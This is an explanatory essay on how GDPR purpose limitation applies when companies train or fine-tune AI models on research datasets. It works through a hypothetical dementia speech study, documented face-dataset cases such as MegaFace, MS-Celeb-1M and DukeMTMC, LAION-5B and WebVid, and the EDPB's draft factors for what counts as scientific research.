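# Purpose limitation and AI models trained on research data

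## The rule, the research route and the question

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must state its purpose and may not later use the information in a way incompatible with that purpose. In the European Union, the principle appears in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and South Africa, China and California have comparable rules.

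Purpose limitation is more lenient towards scientific research than towards most other uses of data. Universities, hospitals and companies have built large collections of personal data under these looser rules, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have put some of them to commercial use. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) quotes the observation that technology companies now do this as standard practice with both datasets and models. Whether purpose limitation can constrain such a company depends on the wording of the law, what a trained model retains of its data, and what regulators can find out and order.

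### What the rule requires

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even without a name, a location, an online identifier or a physical trait is enough if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one individual. Data in which code numbers replace names (pseudonymised data) therefore normally stays within the law's scope while somebody holds the key linking the codes to the names. Anonymous information, which nobody could reasonably trace to a person, is outside the GDPR's scope.

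Processing covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, altering, sharing and deleting it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed. It is responsible for compliance and, under Article 5(2), must be able to demonstrate that compliance to the supervisory authority, the independent public regulator in its country.

Every act of processing needs a legal basis. Article 6(1) lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone, except in ten listed cases. These cases include explicit consent and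 research under a specific EU or national law.

Purpose limitation applies in addition to the legal basis and has two parts. The first requires the controller to collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing, in the Data Protection Hub's *Purpose Limitation (Article 5(1)(b) GDPR)*, explains that the controller must fix the purpose by the time processing begins, and that labels such as "advertising" or "IT security" are too vague. More sensitive data requires a more precise purpose.

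The second half of the rule forbids further processing "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes", so the controller need not show that the new purpose matches the old one, only that the two do not conflict. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging this. Fresh consent, or a statute that meets certain conditions, can permit even an incompatible use. Without either, an incompatible use is unlawful. In Helbing's view, the controller cannot make it lawful by relying on another of the six legal bases and would have to collect the data again for the new purpose.

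Purpose limitation exists because a stored record can easily be reused for any number of purposes, and the person it describes will seldom hear of them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier trace the idea to the American Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, which said people must have a way to prevent their information from being reused for another purpose without their consent. In its 1983 judgment on the national census, the German Federal Constitutional Court objected to the processing of personal data "in reserve".

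The GDPR is laxer than the 1973 principle because it allows compatible reuse without asking anyone. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, defended the same looseness in the GDPR's predecessor. It argued that data already gathered can be useful in ways nobody foresaw, and that the law has to balance this against people's need to predict what will happen to their data. HIIG's *The principle of purpose limitation in data protection laws* (2018) describes Maximilian von Grafenstein's dissertation, which explains more exactly how stating a purpose and limiting later use work together. Having to state a purpose makes the controller identify, before it collects anything, the risks that the processing creates for people's privacy, freedom and equal treatment. The limit on later use then confines the processing to those risks. On this account,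 a patient who gives data for medical research has accepted the risks of medical research, and a use that brings different kinds of risk needs its own justification.

### Research as a privileged purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller adopts suitable safeguards. The same applies to archiving in the public interest, historical research and statistics. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's supervisory authorities agree common positions, interprets this rule in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft of April 2026. In the EDPB's reading, a controller may skip the five-factor test when it reuses existing data for research or gives data to another organisation for that organisation's research.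 The recipient may skip the test too.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute gathers public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It then wants to use the posts to build an app that helps speakers with their spelling, so that it can study how their writing improves. The institute needs no compatibility test to develop the app, because the app serves a research project.

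Reusing data for research still needs a legal basis. The EDPB thinks the original basis will often serve again, but that consent, for example, may not, because people consented to something specific. Lawyers disagree on whether the law requires a separate check of the legal basis at all; Helbing notes the dispute without settling it.

The concession lets controllers reuse data for research almost freely. But when a controller has collected data for research and wants to use it for something else, the EDPB expects it to carry out the usual compatibility test.

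Other rules loosen the terms further while the data stays in research. The controller may keep the data for longer, though it must have a field of research in mind. It may ask for "broad consent" to an area of research when it cannot yet name the projects. It may also refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the research. A university can therefore lawfully hold a larger, older and more loosely described collection of data than a shop can hold on its customers, and such collections are attractive to anyone who trains models. Companies can also qualify as doing research.

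Parts of this law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. The package would also add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published in late November, asked legislators to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 text applies.

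### Datasets, training and weights

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on a training dataset of examples, such as voice recordings, often paired with the right answers. Software runs each example through the program, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It usually goes through the whole dataset many times. The final weights fit in a file that anyone can copy and run without seeing the examples.

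Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that someone else has already trained. The developer continues training on a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a new task. This costs far less than training from scratch, because much of what the first dataset contributed remains in the weights.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier divide the life of a model into training, storage and application, and point out that the people concerned change between stages. The training data describes one group, but the finished model can produce information about anybody, including people who gave no data. When a company runs a model on its customers, the GDPR protects those customers in the ordinary way, but that protection does not cover the people whose data trained it.

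### The dementia recordings

Suppose a university in the EU records 10,000 volunteers for twenty minutes each to study early signs of dementia in speech. It relies on explicit consent. The EDPB advises against relying on consent where illness severely affects a person's capacity to give it, so the university excludes such people, as the institute does in a similar EDPB example about a neurological disease. The consent form names dementia research as the purpose and says that the university will publish the recordings so that other researchers can check and extend the work. If the form left out the publication, publishing the recordings might itself be the first breach.

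The researchers remove the names from the recordings, add each volunteer's age and memory-test score, and train a model to estimate the score from the voice. They put the recordings and the model's weights on a public website. The recordings are still personal data, because a voice, or a remark about a street and a grandchild, can identify the speaker. With the test scores attached, they are also health data.

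Twenty minutes of recorded speech from each of 10,000 people comes to about 3,300 hours, or some 380 gigabytes at a common quality for speech. A model with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 0.2 gigabytes. The weights are too small to be a copy of the whole collection, but they could still retain pieces of it.

A company in the EU sells software that transcribes and rates calls in call centres. The software works poorly for elderly, hesitant callers, and the university's website offers two ways to improve it.

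- **Branch A.** The company downloads the recordings, trains its own model on them and sells the result.
- **Branch B.** The company downloads only the weights, fine-tunes them on calls from its own customers and sells the result. It never holds a recording of a volunteer.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier discuss a similar case in which a hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from patients' voices and an insurer then obtains either the model or the dataset. They assume that both are anonymous, so the GDPR does not prevent either transfer, and they propose a new purpose limitation on the trained model itself to cover such cases. The dementia recordings are a better test of the existing rule, because in branch A the company unquestionably starts with personal data. The commercial use is also milder, since better transcription for old people is not obviously against the volunteers'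 interests, whereas few patients would want an insurer to have a model built from their voices.

### Five premises

For purpose limitation to constrain the company, five things must all be true.

1. The data has a research purpose.
2. Commercial use is a different purpose, and one incompatible with research.
3. The restriction reaches the trained model, and not only the recordings.
4. Somebody can discover the breach.
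5. An authority can order a remedy that works.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. But the premises are not independent, since an authority can hardly order the destruction of a model that the restriction does not reach. Even if a premise failed, the company would not be free to do as it liked. In branch A it would still need its own legal basis and, for health data, one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, and copyright or contract might also restrict it.

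In both branches of the example, the research purpose is easy to establish because the consent form names it. Real data collections are often less clear. The EDPB accepts that a controller may collect data for several purposes at once, of which research is only one. If the university's form had also listed product development, selling a product would fall within the stated purposes and there would be no conflict.

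Branch A depends mainly on incompatibility. Training on the recordings is processing personal data, whether or not the resulting weights are personal data too. The rule therefore applies at least to the training, and the dispute is whether developing better call-centre software is incompatible with dementia research. It is also unclear whose purpose counts, because the company could be seen either as continuing to process the university's data or as collecting data afresh for its own purpose. Under the EDPB's guidelines, neither provider nor recipient has to meet the compatibility test when the recipient does research, which suggests that both must meet it when the recipient does not. The United Kingdom's amended text refers to data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise", which makes it easier to treat the company's download as a separate collection.

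A breach is hard to discover in branch A as well. The company trains on its own machines, and a customer sees only transcripts and ratings. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about a change of purpose, but a company that ignores the purpose limit may also fail to give notice. If the breach is discovered, an order to erase the recordings would leave the trained model on sale, so the remedy depends on whether the restriction also covers the model.

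In branch B, the outcome depends from the start on whether the weights are personal data. If they are not, the company has not processed the volunteers' personal data, and the question of compatibility does not arise for it. If they are, purpose limitation may apply to the download, the fine-tuning and the sale. The EU's regulators have no general answer. When the Irish authority asked when a model counts as anonymous, the EDPB (2024) replied that authorities must assess this case by case.

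Discovery works differently in branch B because the university's weights are public. An investigator can compare them with the weights in the company's product, provided that the company hands those over and fine-tuning has not altered them too much. A remedy is harder to devise than in branch A, because the company has no recordings to erase and the university, which has them, has arguably done what its consent form described. To change anything, an authority would have to act against the weights themselves, in the company's product and perhaps also on the public website, from which others may already have copied them.

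## How openly released research datasets reached commercial products

The dementia recordings are invented, but companies have used real research collections in much the same ways. The documented cases follow four routes. A company may download the original dataset, as in branch A. It may download a derived dataset, which someone else has cropped, cleaned or relabelled. It may download a model that a research group has already trained, as in branch B. Or it may fund or join the research body that collects the data, in which case a commercial interest is present from the start.

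Face recognition is the best-documented field. Companies in the field publish papers that name the datasets they used, and the artist Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace have linked many of those papers to particular datasets. Harvey publishes the results on Exposing.ai.

### Four collections of faces

MegaFace is a dataset of faces taken from photos, including family photos, that people posted on Flickr. Flickr encouraged its users to attach Creative Commons licences, standard permissions that let others reuse a picture on conditions such as crediting the photographer. In 2014 its owner, Yahoo, released a research collection of about 100 million of these pictures and videos without notifying the users. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (New York Times, 2019) reports that two computer scientists at the University of Washington and their students built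 MegaFace from that collection a year later. In *MegaFace* (2021), Harvey counted 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people from 48,383 Flickr accounts, and found that 69% of the photographs carried a licence prohibiting commercial use.

Anyone who downloaded MegaFace had to agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. The university then ran a contest, and more than 100 organisations entered, including Google, Tencent, the Russian firm NtechLab and the Chinese firm SenseTime. The university's download records also list the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, TikTok's parent company ByteDance and, in Harvey's reading of them, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. A download request shows little about how the file was used. SenseTime told the newspaper that its researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. NtechLab said it had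 deleted its copy after the contest and had never trained the main build of its algorithm on the images.

Entrants used MegaFace to test their algorithms. Unlike training, testing scores a model's answers without changing its weights, so the finished product need not retain anything from the pictures. Harvey objects that the results still influence developers' choices, which makes testing hard to separate from building. Under EU law, the testing would still be processing of personal data, and a purpose limit could apply to it. But an authority would have a much weaker case against the product than if the company had trained on the faces.

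In 2016 Microsoft's research division published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million images of nearly 100,000 people that it had gathered from the web. According to *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (Harvey, 2021), the "celebrities" included journalists, academics and several prominent critics of face recognition. Microsoft also issued a list of a million names so that other groups could gather images, and researchers from SenseTime's joint laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used it to collect about seven million more. The dataset's website limited its use to non-commercial research, but staff of Canon, Hitachi, Huawei, IBM, Megvii and SenseTime published work that used it. The Beijing company OrionStar won Microsoft's 2017 contest on the data and advertised the result in a press release.

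Of the four face collections, DukeMTMC is the closest to the dementia recordings, because its researchers did the filming themselves under an approved research plan. In March 2014 a Duke University team used eight cameras to film about 2,000 students walking between classes. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reported that the university's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and release of the data on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. It had put up posters, and nobody asked to be left out, but it is unclear how many passers-by read them or understood what would happen to the footage.

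Harvey's *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (2021) lists papers from companies including Microsoft and IBM, as well as CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime, all four of which the New York Times had named as suppliers of face recognition to the Chinese police. Harvey points out that the dataset's creators wanted to speed up progress in tracking people across several cameras, and that the companies used it for that. This makes the purpose limitation argument harder, because if a controller describes its purpose as a technical task, a company working on the same task can say that it has not changed the purpose. The consent form in the dementia example names a disease, which gives the volunteers a firmer basis for objecting to call-centre software.

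IBM drew its Diversity in Faces dataset, released in January 2019, from the same Yahoo collection as MegaFace. Face recognition systems at the time made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and IBM's researchers wanted to help others measure how varied their training data was. They selected about a million photographs and labelled each face with almost 200 values, such as skin tone and facial measurements, according to NBC News' *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* (2019). When photographers objected, IBM said the project was for research and not commercial purposes, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

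IBM controlled access to the dataset. Applicants filled in a questionnaire, confirmed that they would use the data only for non-commercial research, and waited for an IBM researcher to approve the request. According to the order in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), a Microsoft contractor applied for and received the dataset in February 2019. The contractor was designing a benchmark for a face recognition technology that Microsoft was considering acquiring from another firm. After running Microsoft's software on some of the faces, the contractor judged the pictures unsuitable and stopped using them. Willkie (2022), a law firm, noted in its summary of the litigation that Amazon also downloaded the dataset to evaluate it for its products. Court papers indicate that neither company went on to use it.

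IBM's procedure allowed a benchmark for a corporate acquisition, which is hard to describe as non-commercial research. The facts became public only because two Illinois residents sued under their state's biometric privacy law. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that they lost because the court found Microsoft's conduct too weakly connected to Illinois for the law to apply, so the outcome depended on geography and not on IBM's research terms.

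### What withdrawal achieved

Press investigations in spring 2019 prompted Microsoft and Duke to close their dataset websites. Duke's spokesman said the reason was the departure from the approved plan. Microsoft said at one point that the research challenge was over. In another statement, quoted in Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, it said that a former employee had run the site for academic purposes. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, also saying that its contest had ended. IBM offered to remove individual photographs on request, but NBC News found this nearly useless because IBM had not published a list that would let owners check whether theirs were included.

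Closing a dataset's website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. By 10 June 2019 the MS-Celeb-1M files had reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, and users in at least nine countries were redistributing them. In October 2019 a research group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned subset for a contest, with prize money from Huawei and the Chinese company DeepGlint. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) notes that the group also supplied models trained on the faces. In November 2019 Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M to train a classifier of facial movements, and released a smaller version of the dataset with it.

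The data is still in use. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) compares tools that disguise faces in photographs, using MegaFace and a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M. It aims to protect privacy, keeps to research-only terms, and acknowledges that the original collectors did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. It also shows that researchers could still obtain both collections more than six years after their creators stopped offering them.

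Peng, Mathur and Narayanan provide the most systematic evidence in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They listed 54 datasets of faces and people and chose the two most cited of those their creators had withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 dataset that is still available, for comparison. They then compiled the known derivatives of each dataset, gathered the papers citing any of them, and read a sample of 946 papers to determine which had used the data.

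| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | not withdrawn |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets cover about a fifth of the papers, so the 2020 figures suggest roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in the year after withdrawal. These rough estimates are probably low, because the team kept finding derivatives missing from its list. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier account of the same research by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, had already reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown.

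Most of this continued use involved derived datasets. One, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of pedestrians cropped from the Duke video, for training software to recognise the same person on a different camera. Its makers could produce it automatically from the original's labels, and researchers used it far more often than the original. After the withdrawals, Peng and colleagues still found five derived datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M images and two containing Duke footage. The MS-Celeb-1M licence prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives, but Microsoft had published the licence on the website it closed, so the takedown removed the official copy of the restriction while the images continued to circulate.

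A dataset can also become commercially useful without being changed. For years LFW was too hard for existing software. The best accuracy on its easiest task was 84.5% in 2010 and 99.9% by 2021. Companies accounted for 3 of the 38 results on its website from before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 a warning appeared on the site against using LFW to judge whether an algorithm was fit for commercial purposes, by which time several firms were advertising their scores.

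### Models trained on research data

Trained models kept the non-commercial restriction even less reliably than derived datasets did. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. They found nine more projects with models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is also for non-commercial research. Keras and PyTorch, two standard toolkits for building such models, came with ImageNet-trained models that a company could load with a line of code and build on.

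To find out whether companies used models trained on research datasets in commercial products, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions in which developers asked if this was legal. One reply said that more or less everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not extend to models trained on it, because the opposite would be extremely inconvenient. A PyTorch representative said that, on the advice of its lawyers, the weights might be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, but that nobody could give a definitive answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They point out that a company that trained a model on ImageNet for a product would fairly clearly break the licence, while downloading weights already trained on ImageNet has much the same effect and appears to be common.

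Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, searched in December 2022 for software still using seven withdrawn datasets and found 25 systems, of which eight used MegaFace and four used MS-Celeb-1M. They compare the four with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier, but the apparent fall may only mean that fewer projects name the dataset, because the two studies searched in different ways. Peng and colleagues started from six families of models commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M and looked for repositories offering them. Chen and colleagues entered the dataset's name in a search engine, which would miss any model whose page does not mention its training data.

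Another of their results is more solid. They found 70 popular image-analysis projects that declared both a licence and their datasets. All 70 licences allowed commercial use, but in 31 projects at least one dataset did not allow it, and in 29 the position was unclear. Only ten projects had a licence consistent with their datasets' terms.

### LAION, Stable Diffusion and WebVid

Image generators need far more training pictures than face recognition does, and their developers have turned to lists of web links. In 2022 the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION), a non-profit association registered in Germany, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses, each with the text that accompanied the image on its web page. LAION took the addresses from the archives of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied large parts of the web since 2008. LAION's software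 downloaded each image, used an existing model to check whether it matched the text, and kept the link if it did. Anyone who trains on LAION-5B has to download the images from their original addresses. LAION recommended the list for research and advised against using it in finished products, but released it under a licence that allowed commercial use.

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed the method and trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset assembled by the non-profit LAION. The London company Stability AI paid for the computing, sold access to the model through a website, and let others build products on it. Stability AI had also given LAION computing resources.

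Funding of this kind may change the legal analysis. A sponsor that only pays is probably not a controller, but one that helps decide what data to collect, and for what purpose, may be a joint controller with the research body. Its commercial aim would then be one of the purposes when the data was collected, so the complaint would be that nobody had stated this purpose, rather than that the purpose later changed. The face datasets also had sponsors. Samsung, Google and Intel helped fund MegaFace, and the US Army Research Office helped fund DukeMTMC, but nothing in the published accounts shows that these sponsors chose whom to photograph.

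LAION-5B contained material that would be hard to justify under any research purpose. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in the dataset, some with names in the caption or URL, and in July it reported 190 of Australian children. It had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 5,900 entries. Because it was looking specifically for children, the total cannot be extrapolated from this sample, but it must be far larger. LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the links, but argued that the most effective protection was for families to take the pictures off the web. It had already withdrawn the whole dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and it released a cleaned version in August 2024. These steps did not change the models that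 developers had already trained on the dataset.

WebVid-10M was the video equivalent of LAION-5B. It contained about ten million short captioned clips that researchers at the University of Oxford had taken from the preview pages of Shutterstock, a stock-footage company, relying on the British copyright exception for non-commercial research. In September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, which turns text into short films. Meta's researchers named WebVid-10M among the training data, along with a set of YouTube clips that Microsoft researchers had compiled and a subset of LAION-5B. The Oxford group stopped distributing WebVid in 2024, after Shutterstock demanded it.

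Common Crawl supplies text on an even larger scale. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), by Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation, examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% used a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, and that its files still contained articles that publishers had asked it to delete. Common Crawl denied misleading the publishers. Unlike the University of Washington and Duke, it has always offered its archive to everyone, including companies. Later commercial use is therefore less likely to conflict with that broad purpose, although the purpose could be challenged as too vague to satisfy the GDPR.

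### The charge of data laundering

The day after Meta presented Make-A-Video, the technologist Andy Baio published the essay *AI Data Laundering* (2022) on his blog, Waxy. He argued that companies let universities and non-profits collect data and train models, sometimes with company money, and then use the results commercially. In his view, this shields the companies from accountability and possibly from legal liability. His examples were Make-A-Video, Stable Diffusion and MegaFace.

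The word "laundering" implies intent as well as effect. The effect is clear, since Oxford's researchers could invoke a copyright exception that would have been much harder for Meta to claim, and Meta obtained the clips without collecting them. The next section covers whether LAION's own copying counted as scientific research under German copyright law. Proving intent would take evidence such as a company document showing that it chose an outside collector to avoid legal risk. No such document has emerged in any of these cases.

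Stable Diffusion comes closest, since Stability AI supported both LAION, which collected the data, and the people who trained the model, and then sold the result. Yet LAION's volunteers had published a first list of 400 million images in 2021, a year before Stable Diffusion existed. They also gave the larger list to Stability AI's competitors on the same terms. Outsiders could not tell this arrangement from ordinary sponsorship by a company that expected to benefit. Meta appears only to have downloaded what Oxford had put online, and it presented Make-A-Video as research.

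MegaFace's creators were open about its commercial relevance. Harvey quotes their paper on how somebody who wants to build an application would know which algorithm "is better to implement or buy". Baio wrote that Clearview AI had built its models with MegaFace, but the public evidence for this is the download request in its chief executive's name. Microsoft and IBM collected their face datasets openly under their own names, rather than using a university to conceal their involvement. The contractor who obtained Diversity in Faces promised IBM to use it only for research, and this is the one case in which a company's agent demonstrably made such a promise and then did product work. The contractor may, however, have thought that comparing algorithms was research.

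A company's motive matters less for purpose limitation than Baio's term implies. An incompatible use is unlawful whether or not anybody planned it, and intention mainly affects the size of a fine. Open release is enough to cause the problem, because it lets any number of companies take the data without anyone having a chance to ask what they want it for.

### What outsiders can establish

Nearly everything known about these datasets comes from three kinds of evidence. The first is whether a file or model is still available, which anyone can check. The second is published papers, which name the datasets they use. Harvey and Peng found the companies using the datasets this way. The third is companies' own statements. They sometimes admit using a dataset in a press release, in an answer to a journalist or, like Microsoft and Amazon, under oath.

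The available evidence covers companies' research better than their products. Company scientists name the datasets they use so that others can compare results. Product teams have no such reason to do so, and Peng and colleagues state that their audit does not cover production use. They found no clear evidence of commercial use of DukeMTMC, although surveillance companies had published papers using it. The companies may have kept their experiments separate from their products, as SenseTime said it did with MegaFace, or they may have had no reason to disclose that their products drew on the dataset.

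Direct questions have revealed little about how these datasets were used. When NBC News asked IBM in 2019 what data had trained the face recognition in Watson, its commercial AI service, IBM said the data came from various sources and that it kept the details private to protect its intellectual property. Duke's spokesman said the university had no way of knowing what people had done with the recordings while they were online. Litigation over Diversity in Faces revealed more, but not everything. Microsoft found one copy, which a research intern had downloaded for a separate project, on a server in New York. After more than a year of proceedings, it still could not confirm whether its systems had stored the contractor's copy, or where.

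## What counts as scientific research

Several companies in these cases, including SenseTime and Meta, described their work as research. This matters because data protection law requires no compatibility test for reuse in scientific research. If the call-centre company's training run were scientific research, the case against it would probably fail at the second premise, whatever purpose the volunteers' consent form named.

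The GDPR often uses the term "scientific research", but its binding articles do not define it. Recital 159, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, gives the term a broad meaning that includes "technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research and privately funded research". Work can therefore qualify whoever funds it, and even if it is close to a practical application. A developer could argue that training a model is technological development and so falls within the recital.

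The EDPB resists that argument in its draft guidelines of April 2026. It accepts that the concept is broad, but says that it may not be stretched "beyond its common meaning" and that only genuinely scientific work qualifies. It also says controllers must be able to demonstrate that their purpose is scientific research before they rely on the research rules.

### The EDPB's six factors

The draft lists six factors for deciding whether work is genuinely scientific.

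1. Method: the researchers work systematically, usually by testing a hypothesis or following a research plan. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
2. Ethics: they keep to the ethical standards of their field, which include respect for people's consent to take part and some form of oversight.
3. Verifiability: other people can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The researchers share their results, at once or later, though they may protect trade secrets and intellectual property.
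4. Independence: a qualified team, or one under qualified supervision, is free to choose its questions and methods and to publish what it finds.
5. Objective: the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may also serve a commercial interest.
6. Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways.

If an activity meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. If it misses any, the controller has to justify the claim, which is more likely to succeed when the activity meets more of the factors. The EDPB sets no minimum number and does not rank the factors, so two supervisory authorities could reach different conclusions about the same project.

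Three of the EDPB's examples involve companies. In one, a pharmaceutical company tests a new drug for a rare disease. It hires qualified researchers, submits their plan to an ethics committee and publishes the results in a journal. The trial counts as scientific research even though the company hopes to sell the drug.

In another example, a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies for money from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. It forms a joint research group with a university faculty, gets approval from the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper with its partners. The project qualifies as scientific research, and the EDPB adds that GSPM AI may use the results commercially.

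The EDPB's counterexample is a retail company that analyses its online sales to learn what groups of customers buy and how often they return. Its own marketing staff do the analysis, nobody outside the company reviews or sees it, and the company uses it only to plan its marketing. The EDPB finds that the analysis meets none of the factors.

The start-up has an outside funder, a university partner, an ethics board and a journal article, and the retailer has none of these. Most commercial AI development lies between the two. Trained scientists run careful experiments, but a company decides what they work on and how much they may publish.

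### Applying the factors to model training

The dementia study is an easy case because a university tests a hypothesis about speech, with volunteers' consent, and publishes its work. The two commercial activities in the table below are harder to classify: the call-centre company's training in branch A and an unpublished pre-training run. In pre-training, a developer trains a general-purpose model on a very large and varied collection of data before adapting it to particular tasks. The table's answers are an interpretation of the EDPB's draft, which does not discuss either activity.

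| Factor | Dementia study | Call-centre training | Unpublished pre-training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | met | probably met | probably met |
| Ethics | met | doubtful | doubtful |
| Verifiability | met | not met | not met |
| Independence | met | doubtful | doubtful |
| Objective | met | not met | disputed |
| Contribution | met | possible | probably met |

The call-centre company has a weak case because it wants a better product and has no plan to share what it learns. If it set up a joint project with the university on why transcription software fails with elderly speakers, obtained ethical approval and published the error rates and methods, the project would look much like GSPM AI's. The company could then use the recordings for it without a compatibility test.

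This would leave open what the company may do with the model afterwards. The EDPB's example allows GSPM AI to exploit its "results" but does not make clear whether a trained model is a result in the same sense as a finding about bias. If it is, a company could use a real but modest research project to bring data from dementia research into a product. If the weights still contain personal data, there is a strong argument that selling them is separate processing with its own purpose, which the earlier project's research status does not cover.

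A developer has better arguments than the retailer that its pre-training run is scientific research. Its staff often have doctorates and run controlled comparisons between designs, and they may discover something about how models learn. The EDPB also allows researchers to keep trade secrets, and the developer could say that its data and methods qualify.

The trade secret argument is weak if the developer publishes nothing about the training run. The EDPB treats secrecy as a limit on what researchers share, which assumes they share something. A developer that released a technical report would have a stronger argument, but how much stronger would depend on what the report disclosed. Test scores let outsiders compare the model with others, but outsiders can't check a claim about the effect of the training data if the developer keeps the data's contents secret.

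The objective is the most debatable factor. It concerns adding to general knowledge, and a company that withholds its findings from competitors adds little, although developers often say that their models will benefit everyone and the EDPB does not require a purely public aim. The unpublished run probably does not qualify as scientific research. An experiment within it that has its own plan and a published outcome might still qualify, because the EDPB assesses the activity, not the organisation.

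The university's website also raises a difficulty because the EDPB, which accepts that running a repository of data for future studies can be scientific research, looks at the conditions of access. In its example, a public agency holds records of school pupils. Researchers must be qualified, apply with a detailed plan, and make their results public. They work remotely in a secure system from which they cannot download personal data, and they need ethical approval to see health information.

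The university in the dementia example sets no such conditions, so anyone can download the recordings. The EDPB wants a study's data to be open to criticism, though it says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields or with consent. The volunteers agreed to publication, so it is defensible, but open release makes it harder to describe the website as a research repository in the EDPB's sense. The same is true of MegaFace, whose users only had to accept terms of use.

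### The Digital Omnibus

The guidelines interpret the existing GDPR. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to it as a new Article 4(38). *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the dispute over the proposed definition. Wyber favours having a definition and works with Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for researchers, universities and libraries.

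The Commission's version defines scientific research as "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The work must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

The Commission's wording leaves out the EDPB's factors of method, verifiability and independence. The unpublished pre-training run fails on verifiability and its independence is doubtful, so this wording would remove two of its main problems. The developer would still have to show an ethical process and an aim beyond its own business. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported a single definition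 in their joint opinion on the package but wanted it to be more precise and to include a systematic method, independence, and transparent and verifiable results.

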